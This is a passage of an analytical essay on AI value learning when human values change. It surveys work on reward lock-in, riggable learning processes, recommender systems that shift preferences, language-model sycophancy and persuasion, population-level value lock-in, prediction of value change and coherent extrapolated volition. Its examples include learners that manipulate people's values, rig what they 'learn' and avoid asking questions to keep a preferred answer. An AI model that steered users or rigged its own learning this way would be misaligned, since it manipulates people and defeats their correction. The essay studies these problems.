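Carroll and colleagues show two flaws in another apparent remedy, which is to learn Alice's values once and score everything by that record. This seems to remove any reason for the AI to change her values, because the AI gets no credit for satisfying her later ones.

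The AI may hold a person's values in place. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI records his values. The best policy according to that record is to expose him to conspiracy theories at every step. If he then returned to his old self by chance and asked the AI to stop, the best policy would be to convert him again. This is called reward lock-in. Updating the record from time to time might not help, because the AI would have kept Bob a conspiracy theorist and he would ask to stay one. A more ordinary case is a therapy chatbot trained on what a client approves of today. If he approves of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may go on encouraging them, though he would otherwise have come to question them.

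Second, the AI may push the person away from the recorded values. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that serves his recorded ambition encourages him to become a poet. He comes to hate it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because its record still lists that ambition. He loses 10 points at every step, measured by the values he holds at that step.

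A learner with a fixed record also has no reason to ask Alice about later changes in her values, since nothing she says about them affects its score. The designer removed one incentive to steer her by giving up the moving target that would have kept the learner asking questions.

### Learning processes that the learner can rig

The steering problem can also arise inside the learning process. Armstrong's example of a child who chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask comes from a general analysis of this problem. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's choices can change, on average, what it ends up "learning", and unriggable if they cannot. A process is uninfluenceable if the right answer depends only on facts about the environment, so the learner's actions can reveal the answer but not affect it.

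Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent can gain by manipulating a learning process even when the process is unriggable. In their example, a coin toss decides whether the agent will play White or Black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. The chance that it will end up with the reward for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The rule that a Bayesian's estimates must average out therefore doesn't by itself prevent manipulation.

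Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world, where an agent moves one square per turn and loses 0.1 points each time. Reaching the money is worth 10 points if the right career is banking, and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 if the right career is medicine. The agent can find out which is right by visiting its father, one square away, or its mother, two squares away in the other direction. If it asks neither, it treats the two careers as equally likely. They compared this agent with one whose target was whatever the mother would say if asked, and treated her answer as correct.

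| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the agent with the fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Take the money without asking anyone | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Ask the father, because he is closer, and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

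In the first two rows, the agent already knows what each parent will say. In the first, it asks anyway, because it can count banking as its career only after hearing the answer. In the second, it avoids asking, because the answer would commit it to the career with the smaller reward. So asking, even repeatedly, does not show that a learner is trying to find something out. It may ask to get an answer it wants, and it may stay uncertain on purpose when it expects one it does not want.

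Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every riggable process can lead to an absurd sacrifice, possibly after one relabels the reward functions. The agent accepts an outcome that is certain to be worse by every reward function it is considering, because that outcome lets it choose which function counts in the end. In the career example, suppose that asking the mother loses the agent an extra point, whichever career turns out to be right. The agent still asks her, because 9 points as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

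Their remedy is to define the target so that the agent cannot affect it, which they illustrate with a note in an envelope. An agent told to serve the goal that someone wrote down an hour ago cannot change that goal. An agent told to serve the goal that will be in the envelope in an hour can change it by writing its own note. An agent told to serve the goal that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on again cannot change its goal. It can still write a note, but that note is no evidence of what the goal is.

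Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. This is a serious drawback for an approach whose appeal was that designers would not have to get everything right at the start.

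Changing values add to the difficulty. If Rob affects Alice, its actions can change what she values now. As in the envelope example, Rob could aim at what she would have valued by now if nobody had switched it on. But her answers then become worse evidence about that target as time passes. Suppose that living with Rob moves her liking for the coast up or down by a random half point each month, relative to what it would have been. After 64 months, her actual liking will typically differ from the target by 4 points. The error variance of a single answer, as evidence about the target, will have risen from 4 to 20. Repeating the question won't help much, because all her answers share most of that error.

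The moving-target argument requires that Rob always have a reason to ask Alice about her values and never have a reason to change them, and these requirements conflict. If the target is Alice's actual present values, Rob can learn them by asking her but can also change them. If the target is something Rob can't influence, Rob has no reason to change her, but it also has less reason to ask her as its influence on her builds up. The conflict is mild if Rob has little effect on Alice, so its seriousness depends on how much AI systems actually change people.

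### Measurements of influence

The first evidence came from simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommender systems trained with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. It scored the recommendations by the simulated users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

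| Preferences used for scoring | Trained without the penalty | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised system looks better when measured by how users respond at the time, which is the data a company would normally collect. Its recommendations had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. A second set of training runs gave the same pattern. This agrees with the Bob example, but the simulated users changed in the ways that the researchers' model allowed. The result shows that ordinary training can find a way to shift preferences when one exists, but it doesn't show that real users are as easy to shift.

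The evidence on whether recommender systems entrench real users' opinions is mixed, according to a survey in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). Randomised trials and observational studies have found echo chambers, in which a system entrenches a user's opinions by repeatedly recommending content that agrees with them. Other studies have found the opposite, and systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

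Language models raise a related problem because developers train them on people's ratings. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this resembles scoring a whole conversation by the values the person holds at the end, which rewards the model for winning the rater over by any available means. That would explain why such models tend towards sycophancy, flattering people and agreeing with them. The explanation is plausible, but we would also expect sycophancy if raters simply enjoy agreement and their values don't change.

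Three experiments on people, summarised by Tomašev and colleagues, show more directly that language models can change minds. In a randomised experiment by Jakesch and others in 2023, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. Costello and others reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. In a 2025 study by Salvi and others, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 percent of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person it was addressing. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models are probably more persuasive.

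The conspiracy experiment is Bob's case in reverse, and most people would welcome its result. It also shows that a brief conversation can have a lasting effect. A learner that tracks someone's views mistakes such an effect for a random change in those views unless it keeps track of its own influence.

These experiments measured opinions about policies and facts, which are easier to change than the values a person lives by. The researchers also chose the direction of persuasion or gave the model a side to argue, so the experiments show that a model can persuade people but not that a value learner would have reason to. The experiments therefore give good support to the claim that a learner could steer people's opinions, but the claim that it would steer their values rests mostly on the mathematical models.

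### Lock-in across a population

A model that talks to millions of people can affect how their values develop as a group. Values are locked in when later revision becomes unlikely or impossible. Qiu and colleagues argue that lock-in could result from a feedback loop in which a language model learns people's views from data and repeats them to users, who become more confident of them. The model then learns the strengthened views from new data.

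Their mathematical model has one AI and a number of users, all estimating the same quantity. Each user gets a new noisy measurement at every step. The AI combines the users' beliefs into its own and reports the result to them. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier beliefs, so they count their evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and counts the same evidence again.

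What happens next depends on trust. Let a be the weight that the AI gives to each user's stated belief and b the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A belief that goes from the AI to the users and back returns with its weight multiplied by

(number of users) × a × b.

If this product is below 1, the echo fades and the group's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the estimate has zero probability of converging to the truth. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when a and b are both 0.1. In simulations, the estimates converged towards the true value in 15 runs with a product of 0.9 and settled on a false value in all 15 runs with a product of 1.1.

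The values of a and b would change as the number of users grew, so the threshold may be less alarming than it seems for a system with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group. Fact-checking and an AI's own sources of evidence would also counteract the loop. Their model assumes that users are estimating a fact, and there may be no such fact behind a question of value. The double counting still applies to value learning. A value learner that treats people's answers as independent evidence, when its own earlier advice shaped them, is misspecified and will grow too confident.

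They also ran a text simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played both 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum and an authority they consulted. The authority knew only what the 100 had told it. On all four topics, opinions ended up close to one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, started out split, with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds had bunched at about 0.9. This is weak evidence about people, because every participant was a copy of the same model with instructions about how much to trust the authority.

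Qiu and colleagues took their data on real users from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another site over a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages about morality, politics or religion. They reasoned that if the feedback loop is real, diversity should fall over time, and its trend should turn downward when a new version of a model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

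Diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes for which Qiu and colleagues had data. They then looked at the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for the user, the date, the language and other factors. All six measures of diversity declined after version changes, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the decline on the main measure was not (p = 0.07). Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. What people type into a chatbot also differs from what they value. People may bring a narrower range of tasks to a new version without having changed their minds about anything.

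Tomašev and colleagues study a different mechanism, in which each person has an assistant that learns her values and pulls her back towards what it has learned. Their simulations, published in July 2026, include 1,000 people and a changing environment that determines which values would serve people best. At every step, each person's values move part of the way towards those best values, her neighbours' values and her assistant's estimate of her values, with some random variation. The assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards her current values.

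For one person and a steadily changing environment, they derive the size of her lag. Let w be the rate at which she learns from the environment, s the strength of the assistant's pull, and m the rate at which the assistant updates. She then trails the environment by the distance that it moves in

(s + m) / (m × w)

steps. With their default values of w = 0.05 and m = 0.1, this gives the lags in the table. The last column follows from the same equations and shows how much of a sudden change in the environment a person still has to adjust to 120 steps later.

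| Strength of the assistant's pull | Person's lag, in steps | Gap between the person and the assistant's picture, in steps | Share of a sudden change still to be made after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | Under 1% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10 | 37% |

The gap between the person and her assistant's picture of her is the same in every row. If the assistant checked its accuracy by comparing that picture with her answers, it would find the same small error whether it was holding her back a great deal or not at all. Tomašev and colleagues describe a related "trust trap", in which people keep using an assistant that matches them well, although neither has kept up with changes in the world. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape because it hides any mismatch.

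One simulation runs for 150 steps with a large, sudden change at step 30, and the paper describes the people whose assistants pull strongly as trapped in a persistent state. The equations support a long delay better than permanent lock-in, at least for a single person at the default settings. After 120 steps she has made nearly two thirds of the adjustment, and she would eventually make the rest. The delay is also partly an assumption, since the rule for how people change includes a pull towards the assistant's record of their past.

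The delay can spread to the environment if institutions follow what people value, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. If institutions move towards people's values at the same rate as people learn from their surroundings, and the assistants exert no pull, then under the formula society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. If the pull is 0.1, the speed falls to a third.

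This model gives some support to a learner that keeps asking. If the assistant updates five times as fast, so that m is 0.5, a pull of 0.1 produces a lag of 24 steps instead of 40. A pull towards someone's recent values does little harm because they are close to her present ones, whereas an assistant that stopped learning would hold her to values that were increasingly out of date. Frequent asking reduces this kind of freezing, but it does nothing about Bob's problem, where the AI knows his present values perfectly and gains by changing them.

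Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should relax its pull on a person and update faster when her values are far from those that suit her environment. In their simulations, this lets people adjust after a sudden change. But the assistant needs to know which values suit the environment. The simulations supply these as a list of numbers. In real life, people often disagree about which values those are, and an assistant with its own answer would have another reason to steer them.

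## How well changes in people's values can be predicted

How much a learner can gain by asking people about their values depends partly on how much those values change in ways it could not have predicted. The unpredictable part cannot be larger than the total change, so this section starts with the evidence on how much people's values change.

### How much people's values move

The best evidence comes from panel studies, which ask the same people the same questions every few years. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analysed 183 items from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults. The items covered subjects such as abortion, race, gender roles and church attendance. Each person answered three times over a four-year period between 2006 and 2014.

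Kiley and Vaisey compared two accounts of how a person's answers change over time. In the first, which Rob's random-step model follows, each answer is her last answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since. In the second, she has a settled level, and each answer departs from it only temporarily. If changes last, her second answer predicts her third better than her first does, whereas if she has a settled level, both predict it equally well. To tell these accounts apart, they estimated φ, the share of the predictive weight that falls on the second answer. It is 0.5 when everyone has a settled level, and it approaches 1 when changes last and people answer without error.

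For most items φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 showed no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all of these changes were temporary, about 129 people would have repeated the new answer the third time, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, under 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. By the same calculation, no item showed lasting change in more than 5 percent of people.

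That count is probably too low by half. The total would also be 147 if 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly. But 37 people is only 1.6 percent of the sample.

In the tracking model, if attitudes take random steps with variance q between surveys, and answers have an error variance of r, then φ/(1 − φ) is at least 1 + q/r. A φ of 0.6 therefore means that q is at most half of r. With r = 4, as in Alice's case, that is at most 2 points of variance over two years, or about 0.08 a month, compared with the 1 a month assumed in the earlier example. At 0.08 a month, the variance of Rob's estimate just after an answer would settle at about 0.54 instead of 1.56. If each proposal again carried a penalty of 0.01, Rob would propose only trips with expected values within about 1.5 points of zero, instead of 3.4.

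So the drift in the examples that favoured the moving-target argument was probably too fast, at least for attitudes like these. But even slow drift adds up if it is random. Over twenty years, a φ of 0.6 would allow a variance of 20, or a typical change of about 4.5 points.

An average also hides how change is distributed across people. Kiley and Vaisey warn that a few people making large, lasting changes can raise φ even if nearly everyone else stays the same. A learner would then have little reason to recheck most people, except occasionally to catch a rare large change, even when its estimates had high confidence. Their method also leaves out any shift that moves the whole population in the same way.

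All six items about gay rights showed lasting change, in years when leading politicians were changing their public positions. Confidence in the leadership of the executive branch had the highest φ of any item, but a new president had taken office between surveys, so people may have been applying the same values to a different president. On a few items, including political views and whether people can be trusted, all the evidence of lasting change came from people aged 30 or under, so Rob would have more reason to keep asking Alice at 22 than at 50.

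Four years may be too short to detect important changes in people's values. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six long-running panel studies because other research had found changes after major life transitions. Lersch found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly depending on their past experiences. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and people's answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year.

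Attitudes to abortion law differ somewhat from values, which psychologists often measure with scales that Shalom Schwartz developed. On these scales, people rate how much they care about things like security, tradition, achievement and helping others. Few researchers have used such scales to follow the same adults over time. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most of these studies cover between three months and three years, and most use convenience samples.

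Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used German data covering 18 years for 1,209 highly educated peace activists and 26 years for a representative sample. They concluded that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in earlier life. The agreement between the two samples is reassuring because peace activists are an unusual group.

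Some causes of value change are easier to predict than others. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, which reports on a 12-year Dutch panel, lists three sources that Schwartz proposed: events in society such as wars and pandemics, the physical decline of ageing, and life events such as marriage or retirement. A learner can predict that Alice will age and may have learned that she plans to retire, but it is unlikely to predict the next war. Older people tend to care more about tradition and security and less about novelty and success, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether this difference comes from ageing or from their generation. If it comes from their generation, Rob would be wrong to expect the same shift in Alice as she ages.

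### How well people foresee their own changes

Rob could ask Alice how she expects to change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, and asked them how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they expected to change in the next, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. This belief led them to overpay for future chances to enjoy their present tastes.

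If this is right, people underestimate how much they will change, and a learner that relied on Alice's own prediction would stop asking too soon. But the evidence depends on memory. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study has no data on how much anyone actually changed. People who exaggerate their past changes would show the same gap even if their predictions were accurate. The panel studies give this objection some support, since they find less lasting change than people seem to remember. The comparison is loose, however, because Quoidbach and colleagues asked about a whole decade and included personality and tastes as well as values.

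The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a different objection, which the writer David Berreby reports. Someone may expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose each of Alice's five favourites (a food, a band, a hobby, a friend and a holiday destination) has a 30 percent chance of changing within ten years. Her best prediction for each one is that it will stay the same, but she can also know that there is an 83 percent chance that at least one will change. By Berreby's account, only one of the studies, on personality, compared past and predicted change on equal terms.

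Like Alice here, a random-step learner always has "no change" as its best forecast, and the variance represents its uncertainty. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether people can foresee the direction of their changes, which Alice would have to do for her forecasts to replace Rob's later questions.

### Predicting an answer today

Researchers have tested language models at predicting what a person would answer now, how a population's values will change, and when one person will change her mind. Success at one of these tasks is easily mistaken for success at another. Using prediction to deal with changing values requires foreseeing an individual's changes. If Rob stops consulting Alice and relies on its model, the model has to detect when her values have changed since she last stated them. For a learner that serves a whole town, predicting the population's trend could be enough.

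Models do best at predicting people's present answers. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then asked a language model to use each transcript to answer questions as that person would. Because people's own answers also vary, the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later as a benchmark. The table shows results for General Social Survey (GSS) questions from a revised version of the study that uses a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5.

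| How the answer was predicted | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The richest of these simulations closes about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and how consistently people repeat their own answers. A simulation based on the interview alone reaches 87 percent of that consistency. The figure was 85 percent in an earlier version, so better models may have helped only a little, though the two versions may not have scored the same questions.

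Predictions are less impressive on unfamiliar questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people, in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap expressed as a share of the answer scale. Correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people.

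| Information that the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only modestly better than the 0.629 that random answers score. The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the demographic facts, and a correlation of 0.20 is weak. Park and colleagues report much better agreement, perhaps because they used a newer model and because an interview about someone's life and politics covers many of the same topics as the GSS. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about personality questionnaires, that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured the individual.

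Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built digital personas of members of a Dutch panel from answers given before 2023, then scored them on the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. In the larger of their two tasks, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers when given no personal information, 50.7 percent when given background facts, and 53.1 percent when given a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. The personas did best on questions where people's answers varied little, and worst on subjective questions and for people with unusual patterns of answers.

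This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing what Rob would have to do, but it does not test whether change can be predicted. The personas did not have the person's earlier answers to the questions Jia and colleagues scored them on, so a correct prediction might describe an opinion she had held for twenty years. The score also can't be compared with the simplest forecast, that she will repeat her last answer.

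*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) identifies the same gap in the benchmarks. They mainly measure how well a system predicts held-back answers, and do not show how much future questioning of people it could replace, which is what matters for a value learner.

### Predicting where a population is going

Language models can partly reproduce how societies' values have changed. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four models with the World Values Survey, which has been conducted in many countries since the 1980s. The models got the direction of change roughly right for 83 to 92 percent of the countries, but this was easy because nearly every country in the sample had moved in the same broad direction. No model showed the full amount of change, and the models also showed change in countries where the survey found little.

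The same study checked the timing by shuffling the order of each model's steps. If a model captured the timing of a country's changes, its steps should match the survey better in their original order than in a random one. Gemini and Claude did somewhat better in the original order, while the other two showed no clear difference. *ChronoCulture* (2026) found a similar weakness in six models. They often captured a country's attitudes at one time, but their predictions for different years stayed close together, making its culture look nearly static. Specifying the year did not reliably help.

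These tests measured knowledge of the past, since the models had learned from texts written after many of the changes. A learner that is poor at describing past changes is unlikely to predict future ones well.

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, attempted something closer to a forecast. They divided respondents to the World Values Survey into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups by sex, age, education and income. They trained models to predict each group's most common answer from its answer in the previous survey, five or six years earlier, and from major events in between. Compared with a baseline they call Vanilla, this improved results by up to 31 percent on questions the models had trained on and 34 percent on new ones.

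Those percentages don't show whether the forecasts were more accurate than repeating the group's previous answer. A group's most common answer can also stay the same through a large change in opinion, such as a fall in support for a policy from 90 to 55 percent. The forecasts end with a survey from 2017 and 2018, so a recent model's training data may include reports of its results.

Over centuries, following the latest values has done about as well as forecasting. One challenge in Qiu and colleagues' *ProgressGym* experiments gave extra credit for closeness to the values of later centuries. The highest score, 31.7, went to a system that realigned itself to each century's values in turn, while the best system that extrapolated scored 31.3. With a different training method, extrapolating did better than following (29.5 against 23.3), although both scored lower. These results do not show much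 skill at predicting moral change, but they are too fragile to show that it is unpredictable, because the experiments had only nine steps and the stand-ins for each century's values started from a modern language model.

### Predicting one person's change of mind

The direct tests cover changes over minutes rather than years. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them comments from Reddit, and asked again. They then had six language models simulate each person. All six failed to reproduce people's initial views, and when they started from views they had generated themselves, they also failed to reproduce how people's views changed. The models gave too many people neutral views, and the simulated views changed more often than people's real views did,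 but by smaller amounts. The models also could not rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

Rob may avoid part of this failure, because Alice would have told it her starting view. The errors in how far and how often views move are more worrying. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that models given the personas of real people adopted the opinions of those around them more easily than people did. A learner with this bias would expect Alice to adopt her friends' views when she would have kept her own.

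Simulated people can also change their answers when nothing has happened to them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated people with real ones who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. The real people's answers crossed the midpoint of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases. With one of the two language models tested, the answers of simulated people built by existing methods crossed it in 14.9 to 18.1 percent of cases. The paper's own method reduced this to 7.4 percent. A value learner that consulted an unreliable simulation of Alice every month would see changes of mind that she had not had.

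Only one of these projects follows individuals over many years. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, simulated 100 people from fifteen waves of Understanding Society, a British panel study. They gave each simulated person a memory of events in the real person's life and updated it after every wave. They compared how often simulated and real people moved from one answer to another between waves, using a measure on which 0 is a perfect match. Using life histories instead of a fixed profile improved the score from 0.389 to 0.333 with the language model Llama. It also improved the results with the other two models, though one of those gains was not statistically significant.

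The life histories probably help to capture how much people change in general, but the measure doesn't take into account who changes. Suppose 10 people in 100 switch from yes to no. A simulation that switches 10 other people would get a perfect score but be right about only 80 people, while a forecast that nobody will change would be right about 90. Each simulated person was also given information about events in the current wave, so the method explains changes once the events that may have caused them are known. To predict Alice's values, Rob would have to foresee the divorce as well as its effect on them.

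There is fairly good evidence that models can predict many of the answers people would give today, weaker evidence that they can identify the direction of broad social trends, and almost none that they can predict which individuals will change their minds. The reply from prediction might still succeed without this last ability if people's values hardly change. But anyone who uses the panel studies to show that they hardly change has to accept that the reply then depends very little on Rob's forecasts.

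### A test that would settle it

Nobody seems to have run the test needed to address the dispute. In such a test, researchers would ask several thousand people about their values twice, a few weeks apart, to measure how much answers vary when nothing has changed. They would give a model everything participants were willing to share. For each person and question, the model would estimate the probability of a lasting change in each direction, and the researchers would publicly register these forecasts before anyone answered again. They would repeat the questions perhaps four and six years later to see which changes had lasted. One later round would not be enough, because many people who change an answer later change it back, as 110 of the 257 did on the abortion question.

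Forecasts of changes in people's values would have to beat the assumption of no change, which is hard because that assumption is nearly always right. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 permanently change their view on some question. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a change and 0 for no change. A forecaster who says that nobody will change scores 0.02, and one who gives everyone a 2 percent chance of changing scores 0.0196.

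Now suppose a model correctly gives 100 higher-risk people a 10 percent chance of changing, and ten of them change. It also correctly gives the other 900 a chance of about 1.1 percent. The model has real skill, since people in the higher-risk group are nine times as likely to change as the others. But its score is 0.0189, only about 4 percent better than the score from giving everyone the same chance. With one question, the study would need about 1,900 people for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

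The reply from prediction depends on that percentage, which is the share of the variance that the model predicts. In the earlier example, predicting 90 percent of each step's variance still left Rob with some trips worth proposing, and predicting 4 percent would leave nearly all of them. To reach 90 percent here, the model would need a score below 0.002, so it would have to identify nearly all of the people who change and hardly anyone else.

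Researchers could start a cheaper version now, using long panels such as Understanding Society that already hold many years of answers from the same people. They could give a model the early waves and test its predictions of the later ones. A current model's training data will include accounts of how Britain changed in the meantime, but probably not individual respondents' answers. Comparing people within the same wave would remove most of the advantage of knowing the general trend, so the results would mainly show how well the model predicts which people will change.

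## Whether reflection on values comes to rest

A long panel study could show whether a learner can predict what Alice will value in six years, but not what she would value if she thought things through with far more knowledge and time than anyone has. Philosophers call these her idealised values, and some people would aim a learner at them instead of at her current values. If her reflection has one end point, Rob could work out what it is and aim at it, and her changes of mind would be steps towards it. If it has many end points or none, there may be nothing for Rob to converge on.

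### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for aiming at the end point of reflection is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The proposal extends this idea to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, then act on the wishes that agree.

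Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation of a person's wishes less trustworthy. Spread means the person's thinking could lead to several different results. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. She might agree at once, agree only after years of education, or never understand it.

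Where extrapolations disagree, Yudkowsky wants the AI to do less. If the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open and wait. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

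In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI that finds people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. He accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and he warns designers against forcing an answer. They may try only a few reasonable definitions of "want", because a designer who tried enough of them would eventually find one that produced agreement by chance. In his example of an acceptable search, the designers vary how far the AI extrapolates, try two orders of evaluation, and then give up.

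Yudkowsky's proposal does not assume a single end point. He thinks different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard, and he would accept any of them that made the world a good place to live. He also presents the proposal as a starting procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could replace.

He gives reasons to expect some agreement. People disagree partly because they have the facts wrong, reason badly, or act on impulses they would disown. Hatreds between groups tend to cancel out, since each side wants the other to lose, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. These are good reasons to think reflection would reduce disagreement, but they don't show that it would resolve a conflict, between two people or within one, that survives knowing all the facts. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main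 problems, one of which is that human values may not converge.

### What the end point depends on

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some idealising process. This view works only if the process picks out an answer. The process is meant to turn a tangle of wishes, habits and intuitions into values, so there is no earlier record against which to check the result. If she were a machine with her goal written in a known place in memory, a designer could make her better informed and check that the goal had stayed the same.

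The result of reflection may depend on the order in which a person meets arguments and experiences. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehood or bad logic. An altruist who has not read it may see it as brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it helped her see the truth. Even if she eventually read every book, one she read early could change how she interpreted the rest.

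Whether reflection comes to rest may also depend on which conditions count as ideal. Nearly every account of idealised reflection gives the person full information, but this does not tell her how to weigh loyalty against fairness, or a simple principle against a strong intuition. A person with full information would also be very strange. Carlsmith describes a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines. This being can't explain the appeal, but he insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about whether the being has seen something precious or gone wrong.

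The last difficulty is deciding which version of the person chooses the conditions for reflection. Her present self may be torn about them, or may choose a process that locks in her errors early. Her idealised self can't choose without circularity, because someone must first decide how to idealise her. Carlsmith argues that it isn't enough for the person who comes out of a process to approve of it, since a process that brainwashed him into maximising paperclips could also make him grateful for it. Adding more checks leads to a regress, because if ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years are good judges, a hundred copies thinking for a million years would seem to be better ones.

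A commenter on the essay suggests taking small steps, each endorsed at the one before, and starting with improvements that are easy to trust, such as removing the risk of extinction. The commenter acknowledges that this stops helping once the obvious problems are gone and the hard questions about which idealisation is best remain.

Carlsmith concludes that people partly have to create their values by choosing. His argument shows that full information and self-approval do not guarantee that reflection converges, though he says several times that it may. He also thinks a good deal of divergence might be tolerable. His possible idealised selves may disagree about many things, but hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can safely rule that out now.

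### A formal model of one person's reflection

Much of this argument is about whether a process of reflection would settle, and philosophers have begun to test this by simulating reflective equilibrium. In this process, a person adjusts her principles to fit her judgements and her judgements to fit her principles until the two agree. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of inference, and its name to John Rawls, who brought it into ethics.

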